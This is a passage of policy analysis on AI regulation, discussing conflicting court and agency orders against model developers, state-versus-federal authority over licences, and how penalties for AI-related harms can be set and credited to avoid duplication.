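Orders can also conflict. The family might want a working copy of the model for experts to examine, while the agency wants every copy destroyed. A sensible compromise would be to keep one copy on an isolated computer. In another case, a consumer court might order a developer to warn the public about a flaw, while a security agency has ordered the developer to keep it secret until grid operators fix it. A valid federal order would generally override a state court's order, but the company might not know for weeks which one to obey.

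Conflicts among the states may be more likely. OpenAI can block teenagers in Florida and serve them in Georgia, but it can't train a model differently for each state. If a Kansas court accepted an outside auditor's report as proof that a self-improving model was safe, but a Montana court demanded stronger proof, OpenAI would have to meet Montana's standard everywhere. The case for exclusive federal control of licences therefore also applies to court orders that halt development.

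Companies reasonably worry about paying twice for the same conduct. The constitutional rule against double jeopardy offers them little protection, because it mostly concerns criminal punishment and lets state and federal governments each prosecute under their own laws. But penalties from nine states aren't necessarily duplicates, since each state can punish the deception of its own residents. The number of violations may matter more than the number of lawsuits. The maximum penalty in Florida would be $10,000 if a court treated a misleading advertising campaign as one violation, but $500 million if it counted a violation for each of 50,000 teenagers who signed up.

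Making a company pay more than the harm it caused can be reasonable when regulators miss some violations. Suppose a violation causes $100 million in harm, and a company that is caught pays $100 million in compensation plus an equal penalty. If regulators catch every violation, the company pays twice the harm it causes, which may make it too cautious. If they catch only half, its expected payment per violation is $100 million, equal to the harm. Hidden harms, such as unfair rejections by hiring software, therefore justify a larger penalty than harms that everyone notices, such as a blackout.

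Regulators can still avoid duplicate penalties. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to consider earlier fines on the same company for the same infringement, and an American law could require a similar credit. The credit should apply only to penalties and should not reduce what a court awards the families of people harmed by a developer's model, because they receive none of the money the developer pays a security agency in fines.
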